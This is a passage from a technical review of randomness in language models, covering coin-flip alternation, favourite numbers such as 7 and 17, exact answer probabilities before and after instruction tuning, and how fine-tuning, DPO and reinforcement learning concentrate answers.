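The last row gives the average squared error of a statistical model that Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted to predict the eighth flip from the seven before it. For a fair coin, the best prediction is always 0.5, for an error of 0.25. If a source switches sides with probability $a$ and has no other pattern, the lowest achievable error is $a(1-a)$. People's 60% switching rate gives 0.24, which matches the published figure, so over-alternation alone could account for nearly all of the predictability in human flips. A 70% rate gives 0.21. In one comparison, Llama 3 scored 0.149, as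 predictable as a source that switches 82% of the time. But Llama 3.1 scored 0.248, which is closer than the human figure to a fair coin's 0.25.

Most of the models also avoided long runs, and three heads in a row almost never appeared in any model's output. GPT-4 often just alternated between heads and tails at a temperature of zero. GPT-3.5, the exception, leaned towards tails at low temperatures and sometimes produced five or more identical flips in a row.

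Higher temperatures weakened the patterns without removing them, and made more replies unusable. At a temperature of 1.5, Van Koevering and Kleinberg had to discard 45% of GPT-4's replies and 80% of Llama 3.1's, compared with 10% and 17% at a temperature of 1. Some patterns changed little. For example, Llama 3 began 638 of 655 sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin produces one time in sixteen. At the highest temperature, it still did so 82% of the time.

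### What people do when asked to be random

People preferred 7 long before language models existed. In 1976 the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka reported in *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices* that they had asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. According to Ansari, 28.4% of the 1,770 people in this study and three earlier ones chose 7, compared with the 10% expected if each number were equally likely.

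Kubovy and Psotka argued that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. They conjectured that people arrive at 7 by rejecting the digits that seem too obvious: 0 and 1 are at the end of the range; 5 is the traditional midpoint; 2, 4, 6 and 8 are even; and 3, 6 and 9 are multiples of three.

Their other results fit the idea that the setting matters more than the digit. When the range was 6 to 15, only 17% chose 7, according to the newsletter post *Catch-up service*. When asked for a number from 20 to 29, 27.7% of 166 people chose 27, but only 15.5% of 139 people chose 77 when asked for a number in the seventies. Kubovy and Psotka thought 77 looked too trite to pass as spontaneous. Other psychologists have attributed the preference for 7 to its cultural prominence, and *A short note on number preference* argues for combining the two explanations.

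When people try to produce random sequences, their best-known error is alternating too much. *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series generation* summarises experiments in which people also rated coin sequences that switch 60 to 70% of the time as more random than sequences that switch half the time. In the number sequences people produce, immediate repeats are the least common pairs. One explanation, described in *Joint Cognition*, is that people automatically suppress the answer they have just given.

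Limited memory can't be the whole explanation. In an experiment in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, the alternation rate in people's own sequences fell to 50% once they had seen enough truly random ones, and their judgements of other sequences changed in the same way.

Part of the apparent bias may come from learning about chance from short sequences. Of the eight possible results of three coin flips, four contain heads followed by tails, but only three contain two heads in a row. Both pairs occur equally often in total, because three heads in a row contain the heads-heads pair twice. Someone who remembers only whether a pair occurred would still find heads followed by tails more typical. By this kind of measure, *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* found that human sequences closely resemble those of a fair coin. How biased people appear therefore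 depends on the measure, and *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) notes complaints that the variety of measures makes studies hard to compare.

### Whether models copy these habits

Models learn from human writing, so they may have copied these shared tendencies from it, but they are unlikely to have done so by directly imitating written-out coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched more than two million documents from public collections of the kind used in training and found fewer than twenty sequences of ten or more flips. Strings of the letters H and T mostly came from computer code, where the letter after an H was usually another H. Still, the models alternated too much in all eight ways of describing the task, including taking random steps to the left or right and assigning patients to a treatment.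 If the habit comes from human text, the models must have learned it from something more general than examples of coin flips.

The details also differ from people's. Among people, 87% started with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 67% did when they mentioned tails first. At a temperature of 1.5, Qwen showed the opposite effect, starting with heads 47% of the time when heads was mentioned first and 91% when tails was. Llama 3 switched sides in 65% of its flips when it wrote the letters with spaces between them, but in only 38% when it had to leave the spaces out, so its bias changed from switching too often to switching too rarely. A person's belief about what randomness looks like probably wouldn't depend on the spacing.

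For single numbers, Ansari checked each part of Kubovy and Psotka's conjecture against open models. Instruction-tuned models almost never chose the ends of the range, which fits the conjecture. They preferred odd numbers consistently only when the range went up to 100, and they hardly avoided midpoints. They also strongly avoided round numbers, a tendency that is absent from the account of human choices and from base models.

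*A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance on Random Number Generation Tasks* (Harrison, 2024) adapted a number task from psychology for ChatGPT-3.5. The model repeated numbers less often than people did. It also placed neighbouring numbers, such as 4 and 5, next to each other less often. People already repeat numbers less often than chance would, so the first difference takes the model further from chance. The second may bring it closer, because counting makes neighbouring numbers come easily to people. A model can exaggerate one human habit and lack another, so "human-like" is too coarse a description of these results.

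### Which people to compare a model with

GPT-4o chose the number 7 in 97% of 200 separate calls, compared with 28.4% of people, but this difference doesn't establish that the model is far more biased than humans. The human figure comes from asking many people once each. Calling one model 200 times with the same prompt is more like asking one person 200 times and erasing their memory of each question before the next, which nobody can do.

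The difference can be very large. Suppose each of ten people has a different favourite digit and gives it every time. Their pooled answers are perfectly even, while each person is completely predictable. In general, if person $i$ has answer distribution $\pi_i$, the pooled distribution of $m$ people is the average of the $\pi_i$, and its distance from the even distribution $u$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\pi_i,\ u\right) \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{TV}(\pi_i,u)$$

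because opposite biases cancel in the pool. Crowds therefore look at least as random as their average member, and usually more so. The 28.4% share for 7 puts the crowd at a distance of at least 0.18. The average passer-by could be anywhere from there to 0.9, the maximum for ten digits. GPT-4o's 97% means a distance of at least 0.87, which might be well above the average person's or slightly below it. The passers-by also answered a different question, since the first number that comes to mind need not be a random one.

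A group of people is better compared with a group of models. On the range from 1 to 100, the six models in the earlier comparison had five different favourites, so their pooled answers vary more than most of the individual models' answers do. Models differ much less on the range from 1 to 10, where 7 was the most probable answer in 28 of the 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt format that Ansari tested. This suggests that models agree on 7 more than people do, although the 33 results are far from independent because many of the models come from the same few companies and some appear twice.

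Alternation is a fairer basis for comparison, because a model's reply of 20 flips and a person's 20 flips are both sequences in which each flip can depend on the earlier ones. On this measure, the claim that models are more biased than humans has some support, at least for several older chat models that wrote their flips with spaces, but Llama 3.1's low predictability shows that it does not hold for all models. The share of sequences that start with heads has the same problem as the single numbers, since the human 80% is a share of people and the models' figures are shares of repeated calls. Van Koevering and Kleinberg treat the human data as reference points, not experimental controls, because the figures come from earlier studies with their own instructions and participants.

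The mismatch matters most to researchers who use repeated calls to a model in place of survey respondents. They need data on how people differ from one another, but a thousand calls with the same prompt show only how one model's answers to that prompt vary.

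## Exact answer probabilities before and after instruction tuning

A researcher with access to a model's weights can calculate its answer distribution before any sampler is applied. Ansari did this in October 2026 for 18 lines of open models, asking each for a random whole number from 1 to N, with N between 5 and 100. Fifteen of these lines have usable results for both the base model and its instruction-tuned successor, so comparing the two also shows what post-training changes.

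### From token probabilities to the probability of a number

The probability that a model answers with the number $n$ is

$$P(n) = \sum_{v}\Big[\prod_i p(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\Big] \times p(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the two spellings of $n$, the product covers the tokens of each spelling, and the last factor is the probability that the reply ends there.

The last factor is needed because one number can begin with another, as 17 begins with 1. Suppose a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, and the model starts its reply with a 1 with probability 0.40. After the 1, it stops with probability 0.05 and writes a 7 with probability 0.60. After 17, it stops with probability 0.99. The answer 1 then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, and 17 has a probability of 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.99 ≈ 0.24. Without the stopping factor, 1 would seem to have a probability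 of 0.40 and look like the model's most likely answer, because every 17 would also count as a 1.

Summing $P(n)$ over the whole range gives the probability that the model replies with a bare number. Ansari divides by this total to get the distribution over valid answers, and excludes models whose total is below 0.10. The limit matters for the base version of Mistral-7B, whose valid answers make up just 2.7% of its output. The distribution over those answers is only 0.061 from uniform in total variation distance (TV), closer than that of any model in the comparison.

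As a check, Ansari also sampled 5,000 replies from the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The most common answer, 15, made up 57.9% of valid answers by calculation and 58.7% in the sample. The calculation has no sampling error, but it leaves out unusual spellings, such as 17 written as separate tokens for 1 and 7 when the tokeniser has a single token for 17. Rounding also affects the results. The distributions typically differed by a TV of about 0.02 between two computers that stored numbers in different formats.

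### Fifteen models before and after tuning

Ansari gave the base models a pattern to continue: two examples, a number from 1 to 7 with the answer 4 and a number from 1 to 12 with the answer 9, and then the real request. The tuned models received the request in their usual chat format, with "Answer:" already in place at the start of the reply. In both cases a number was due next. These are the results for numbers from 1 to 30, at a temperature of 1 and with no trimming of the candidate tokens:

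| Model | TV from even, base | TV from even, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 12 | 14 |
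| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

All 15 tuned models are further from an even choice than their base models, as measured by total variation distance (TV). The largest possible TV with 30 numbers is 0.967, and Google's Gemma-3-4B nearly reaches it after tuning, when it answers 17 with a probability of 99.96%. The base model closest to an even choice is OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its most likely number, 19, has a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for an even choice. Tuning raises its TV from 0.063 to 0.520.

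Eight of the 15 pairs are Qwen models, so the pairs aren't 15 independent tests. But they come from five developers, and every developer's models move in the same direction. The different prompts are a more serious worry, since a chat format might concentrate the answers by itself. An experiment by Jang and colleagues, described below, avoids this problem by giving both versions the same prompt.

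### Which numbers lose probability

The base models already avoid the ends of the range to some extent. On the range up to 30, they typically give 1 and 30 about a third of the probability of an average number in between. This may partly reflect the prompt, since neither of the example answers, 4 and 9, is at an end of its range. In the tuned models, the ratio is typically less than one ten-thousandth.

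The change is clearer for round numbers. On the range up to 100, base models typically give multiples of 10 about 92% of their fair share, while tuned models give them almost none. Other multiples of 5 fall from 110% of their fair share to 16%. The avoidance of round numbers therefore seems to come from post-training. Odd numbers on this range are already slightly more likely than even ones before tuning, and the gap grows afterwards. Excluding each model's most likely number, the ends of the range and all multiples of 5, an odd number typically has 1.16 times the probability of an even one in base models and 2.09 times in tuned models.

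Tuning doesn't give the models a common favourite, except on very short ranges, where most base models already share one. For numbers up to 30, the most common favourite among tuned models is 17, which ranks first in 14 of the 33 combinations of model and prompt format. For numbers up to 100, it is 42, which ranks first in 13 of the 33. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 pairs and lowered it in the other five. In Gemma-3-4B it rose from 3% to nearly 100%, while in Qwen3-1.7B it fell from 18% to 0.04% and 15 became the favourite at 99.3%. One famous number in the training data therefore can't explain the general pattern.

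### How little the sampler changes

Ansari also calculated how each distribution would change if a sampler trimmed it. At a temperature of 1, top-p sampling at the common setting of 0.95 adds a median of 0.035 to the TV from an even choice, and at most 0.082. The smallest difference between a base model and its tuned version is larger, at 0.115. Trimming has to have a small effect here because top-p at 0.95 can discard at most 5% of the probability at each token, and these answers are only a token or two long.

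The main exception was Qwen3-0.6B at temperature 0.7 in the plain chat format. On one computer, trimming raised the most likely answer's share of valid answers from 58% to 80% and cut the number of possible answers from 30 to 5. Only about 15% of this model's replies were bare numbers, and most of the rest began with words such as "Sure". Discarding 5% of all replies can therefore remove a large share of the valid ones, which probably explains the jump.

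Raising the temperature doesn't repair a strongly skewed distribution either. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, then read the token probabilities that OpenAI's programming interface returns. The logit of A was 14.75 higher than that of B. For a gap of $g$ between two logits, the ratio of the two probabilities at temperature $T$ is $\exp(g/T)$. With a gap of 14, a ratio of 70 to 30 requires

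$$\exp(14/T) = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{14}{\ln(7/3)} \approx \frac{14}{0.847} \approx 16.5$$

The full gap of 14.75 needs a temperature of 17.4. The interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which a gap of 14 still makes A about 1,100 times as likely as B.

A temperature of 17 would be useless anyway, because it also raises the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. If there are 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 40 below that of A, their combined probability is negligible at a temperature of 1. At 16.5, each is about 9% as likely as A, so the model would write A or B only about once in 6,000 replies.

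Without the stated percentages in the prompt, the logit gap between A and B was only 6.5, so stating that B should come up 30% of the time made B less likely. When the target was 50% each for the numbers 1 and 5, the gap was 9.2. No finite temperature can make the two numbers equally likely, because their logits are unequal.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* reports a similar failure with open models. West and Potts asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a number from 0 to 10 and raised the temperature of each tuned model until its next-token distribution was at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models still distributed probability less evenly among the valid answers than the base model did. Much of the additional spread was over tokens that weren't valid answers.

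### What each stage of training adds

Jang and colleagues extended these comparisons from equal chances to unequal targets, using three pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (network weights) and counting 200 answers per target. The five targets were an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. The average TV from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. With so few answers, a perfect sampler would show a TV of about 0.03 to 0.06.

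Tuning didn't make every result worse. On the 70/30 choice, the tuned Llama missed the target by 0.02, while its base model missed by 0.15. For a target of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10%, the base models did no better than a program that ignored the percentages and chose evenly among the five options. They missed by 0.30 to 0.36, and the program would miss by 0.30. Their near-even answers to requests for a random number may therefore come more from having no strong preference among plausible continuations than from following the instruction.

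OLMo-2's developers released the model after each stage, so the stages can be compared individually. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example replies. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

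| OLMo-2-7B after | Mean TV from the five targets |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only (base) | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the increase. Each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so these figures don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would do on its own.

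West and Potts found a similar order with other models built on Llama 3.1. They collected 1,500 valid answers from each version, and 7 was the most common even in the base models, though by a much smaller margin. The version with only supervised fine-tuning spread its answers more evenly than the versions with further training. They also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that read their probabilities and searched the most likely of seven hiding places. A player who picks each place equally often escapes 86% of the time. At 70 billion parameters, the base model escaped 76% of the time, the version with supervised fine-tuning 53%, and the version with the same developers' full post-training 33%.

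In another experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the strength of the change from base to tuned model. They subtracted each weight of the base model from the matching weight of the tuned model, then added α times each difference back to the base model. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 extends the change a quarter further than the developers did. All versions received the same prompt, in the question-and-answer format suited to base models.

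| Fraction of the tuning change (α) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, all post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The mean TV rises almost steadily with α, so the change in the weights degrades sampling even when the prompt stays the same. The chat format may also raise TV. Tuned Qwen2.5 had a TV of 0.459 in this test and 0.540 with its usual chat prompt, but OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning had nearly the same TV in both cases (0.317 and 0.321).

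Further training on ordinary text doesn't have this effect, so the effect depends on the kind of training and not just the amount. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, without teaching it to follow instructions. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and much better than the instruction-tuned version's 0.540.

### Larger models and models that reason first

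Ansari tested no model above 8 billion parameters and used one main prompt, in English. Outsiders can't repeat the full calculation on the largest commercial models. The study by West and Potts gives some reason to think that increasing a model's size doesn't fix the problem. When asked for a single number, the 70-billion-parameter models spread their answers less evenly than the 8-billion-parameter versions did, for base and tuned models alike. However, the larger models ran at a lower numerical precision, which might have affected the results.

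Written reasoning makes exact answer probabilities even harder to obtain. By default, Qwen3 starts almost every reply by opening a block of reasoning, so the probability that its first token is a digit is practically zero. Ansari closed this block in advance to force an immediate answer. With reasoning on, the answer distribution is a sum over every text the model might write before the number, and there are far too many of these to list. Gu and colleagues point out that reading the token probabilities after one finished piece of reasoning doesn't help, because that reasoning may already have determined the number.

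Gu and colleagues therefore also switched reasoning off when they read the probabilities of the ten digits in two reasoning models. Tuned Qwen3-8B put 97% of the probability on just two digits, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%. The TV from an even choice was 0.77 after tuning and 0.12 before. For OLMo3-7B, it was 0.65 after tuning and 0.11 before, and the tuned model gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. These results agree well with Ansari's, but users rarely see reasoning models answer with reasoning switched off. For reasoning models in normal use, the evidence still comes from counting their answers.

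### Rewards and the penalty for change

One explanation starts from the objective that developers use in much of preference training and reinforcement learning. The model $\pi$ should earn a high reward $r(y)$ for its replies $y$ without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage. A common version of the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

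The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

This objective has an exact best solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r(y)$ and putting the result into the objective gives

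$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Each probability under the best model is thus proportional to the reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

With a small β, this turns slight differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer 42 or 88, β is 0.1, and the reward for 42 is 0.3 higher. The ratio of their probabilities becomes $\exp(0.3/0.1) = e^3$, or about 20 to 1. If 42 had the same advantage over each of the other 99 numbers, its probability would rise from 1% to 17%. An advantage of about 0.59 would raise it to 78%, the share of 42 in GPT-4o's answers.

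A reward model scores one reply at a time, with no information about whether the language model gave the same number in the last hundred conversations. Without the KL penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Even with the penalty, equal scores don't make the choice fair. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that the optimum keeps the ratios between equally rewarded answers as they were in the reference model. A fair choice would require rewards that exactly cancel the reference model's bias. If that model gave 7 four times as often as 3, then with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the reward for 7 would have to be lower than the reward for 3 by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14.

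*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to make a concentrated distribution the target of training. On this view, a narrow range of answers can mean that training succeeded. But training can also narrow a model's answers when the optimum doesn't require it. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity* cites observations that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes correct answers less varied, although the formula doesn't require the ratios between them to change.

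The formula doesn't explain why one number would get a higher reward than another. If the base model were the reference for Gemma-3-4B and every number except 17 got the same reward, 17 would need a reward about 1.1 higher at β = 0.1 for its probability to rise from 3% to 99.96%, which would be a strange difference for a reward model to have learned.

### Do people reward typical answers?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a reason why some answers might earn more. Psychologists have found that people like familiar text that is easy to read, so the people who rate replies may favour typical ones. The proposal models the reward as

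$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the actual quality of the reply and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. (The full model has a noise term as well.) Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta\big)$$

If all answers are equally good, as they should be when the task is to pick a random number, only the first factor matters. Raising probabilities to a power greater than one has the same effect as lowering the temperature: it makes the reference model's most probable answers more dominant.

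To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, so any difference in their helpfulness scores had to come from something else. Replies that a large base model found more probable tended to get higher helpfulness scores, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, and a number that was twice as likely as another would become about 100 times as likely. This is only an illustration, because α depends on the scale of the ratings and β is specific to a training run.

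In a small study of poems, West and Potts found that people's overall preferences correlated with how pleasant a poem was (rank correlation 0.34) but not with how original it was (−0.08).

There is fair evidence that people prefer typical text, and Ansari's results can be used to test whether this explains the favourite numbers. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which doesn't change their order, so if post-training only sharpened the base model's preferences, each tuned model would keep its base model's favourite. Only three of the 15 do: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B. The base version of Gemma-3-4B gives 5 about twice the probability of 17. An exponent of 6.7 would increase that ratio to about 90 to 1, but the tuned model almost always answers 17.

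This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but a weaker version is still possible. The reference model in preference training is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which may already favour a different answer than the base model does. The difference in prompts could also matter, since several base models' probabilities are so close to even that a small change in wording might change which answer they favour. A preference for typical answers could then strengthen a choice that arose for some other reason.

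### Concentration without any rewards

Answers also become more concentrated before any training on preferences or rewards, which is a problem for both explanations. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised OLMo-2's mean TV from 0.236 to 0.321. The tuned version of Mistral-7B has a mean TV of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model, although its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as text prediction, applied to example replies. Its loss for a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. This objective allows a fair choice. If the training set contained the same request many times, with all the numbers from 1 to 100 equally common as answers, the average loss would be lowest when the model gave each number a probability of 1%. But if the set contains only one example, with the answer 42, the loss is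 lowest when the probability of 42 is 1. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes the target as putting all the probability on the example's token, and finds that models are already in a low-entropy state when reinforcement learning begins. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that small, carefully selected training sets lead models to overfit the dominant patterns and neglect rarer ones. Most example requests also have one best answer, and a model may carry this pattern over to requests that have a hundred equally good ones.

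The training examples seem to matter as much as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3 through post-training. They measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning, on 15 tasks such as summarization, mathematics and story writing. These tasks don't involve random choices, so the results are only indirect evidence here.

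| Version of Olmo 3 | Lost in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 62% | −4 points | +4 points | 38% |
| Instruct | 38% | −23 points | −5 points | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | only stage | 93% |

The Think version trained on examples written by two other models and lost most of its diversity at that stage. The Instruct version started from the Think version after supervised fine-tuning and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. It regained some of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed it. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all of its diversity. Turning off the Think version's written reasoning didn't restore its diversity, which suggests that the loss was already in the weights.

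A preference for typical text could still affect supervised fine-tuning, because other tuned models often write the training examples. People's ratings may have shaped those models, and a new model trained on their examples would learn the same tendencies. This would reconcile the typicality explanation with concentrated answers in models that had no preference training, but none of these experiments tests it.

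Studies of other kinds of text differ on which training stage reduces diversity most. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage that removes the most diversity differs between model families, and that on some tasks models' outputs are more varied than the target. The order of the stages may explain part of the disagreement, because later stages have less diversity left to remove.

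Tracing a favourite answer to its source requires the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Ansari suggests that human number habits could have entered in the same way, but considers this untestable because the post-training data of the models in the study isn't public. OLMo-2 may be an exception, since Jang and colleagues say its full pipeline has been released. Someone could search its training examples for requests for random numbers and check whether 17, the tuned model's favourite in the range up to 30, is unusually common among the answers.

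## Describing a distribution compared with sampling from it

Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same five target distributions in two ways. In one task, the model had to give a single answer according to stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. In the other, it had to set out the whole distribution in one reply. The distribution of the single answers differed from the target by a mean total variation distance (TV) of 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.03 for the descriptions. Jang and colleagues call this the "KNOWS/DOES split", and Gu and colleagues write of a "knowing-doing gap". Both names suggest that the model knows the right distribution but fails to act on it. Whether that is true depends on how much knowledge a correct description requires.

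### Ten prompts for the same targets

The five targets were an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, a two-peaked distribution over five options (40, 10, 0, 10 and 40%) and a lopsided one (50, 20, 10, 10 and 10%). Eight prompts asked for one draw, in 200 independent calls per target at a temperature of 1. One was the bare request, and the other seven each added something that might help. Two other prompts asked for a description of the distribution. One asked for a list of 20 draws whose frequencies matched the target, in ten calls per target. The other asked for the probabilities themselves, in one call, and an ordinary program then made 200 draws from them.

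| Prompt | TV, fair coin | TV, 70/30 | Mean TV, five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw: bare request | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.52 |
| One draw: reports the model's measured frequencies | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.47 |
| One draw: user apologises for unclear instructions | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.48 |
| One draw: discusses "the assistant" in the third person | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| One draw: names the bias and asks the model to counteract it | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.52 |
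| One draw: shows 20 examples that match the target | 0.485 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| One draw: steps to follow silently | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.43 |
| One draw: written sampling algorithm | 0.435 | 0.300 | 0.48 |
| Description: list of 20 draws | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.03 |
| Description: probabilities | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

A program that always gave the most likely option would have a mean TV of 0.54, hardly worse than the bare request. The written probabilities may have been exactly right, because even 200 draws from perfect probabilities would typically miss these targets by about 0.04.

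Naming the bias reduced the error on the 70/30 target but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on the two-peaked one. A model that always answered 1 or always answered 5 would have an error of only 0.60 on the two-peaked target. For the error to reach 0.78, at least 78% of the answers must have been 2, 3 or 4, which should have made up 20% in total.

The written algorithm shows most clearly where the draw goes wrong. The model states the cumulative probabilities, picks a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and gives the option whose interval contains $u$. The sampler outside the network chooses tokens in the same way. For the 70/30 target, a $u$ below 0.7 gives A and a higher one gives B. Every $u$ that GPT-4o wrote for this target lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the model answered A all 200 times even though it followed the algorithm correctly. On the lopsided target, its answer matched the option given by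 $u$ in only 20% of replies.

With this prompt, the model describes the target distribution before choosing, but its choices still fail to follow it. Gu and colleagues supplied the missing randomness by adding an externally generated random number to the prompt. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters then converted that number into draws that fitted a uniform distribution over ten digits.

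Jang and colleagues also found this split in five other models tested on the same targets. The models' lists of 20 stayed within 0.05 of the targets. Single draws missed by 0.29 on average for GPT-5.4 and by up to 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4 was less rigid than GPT-4o and missed the 70/30 target by only 0.13.

### Reversing the percentages

The percentages in the prompt affected which option GPT-4o gave, but it gave the same option every time. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, so that A should come up 30% of the time and B 70%, the model switched from A to B in all 200 calls. A default toward A therefore doesn't fully explain its original answers, even though it also answered A in all 200 calls when the prompt gave no percentages.

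Another target required the model to choose 1 and 5 half the time each and never choose 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 in all 200 calls, so it avoided the forbidden numbers but never gave 5. A single reply can satisfy the ban but not the even split.

### Why a list counts as a description

A list of 20 draws looks like sampling, so its success needs explaining. Jang and colleagues varied the length of the list, with 40 lists for each length and target, and pooled the entries:

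| Target | 1 entry | 2 entries | 5 entries | 10 entries | 20 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice, 1–5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Lopsided | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A list with one entry is a single draw, so the full error returns. With two entries, the model can match a fair coin exactly by writing one heads and one tails.

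The order of the entries confirms that the model mostly builds its longer lists to match the target. Jang and colleagues compared the ten lists of 20 for each target and found almost the same order every time, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. For the fair coin, the entries tended to alternate, and for the lopsided target, identical entries were grouped in blocks. The first entry of such a list would therefore be a highly predictable random choice. The shortest lists were less consistent. Repeating the same two-entry list could produce only 0, 50 or 100% A, so the pooled error of 0.06 on the 70/30 target means that the model's two-entry lists varied between calls.

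Post-training, which makes single draws worse, doesn't seem to harm this ability. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lists had a mean error of 0.08 with the base model, whose prompt included one worked example of a list, and 0.06 with the instruction-tuned version.

### Is the description only a copy?

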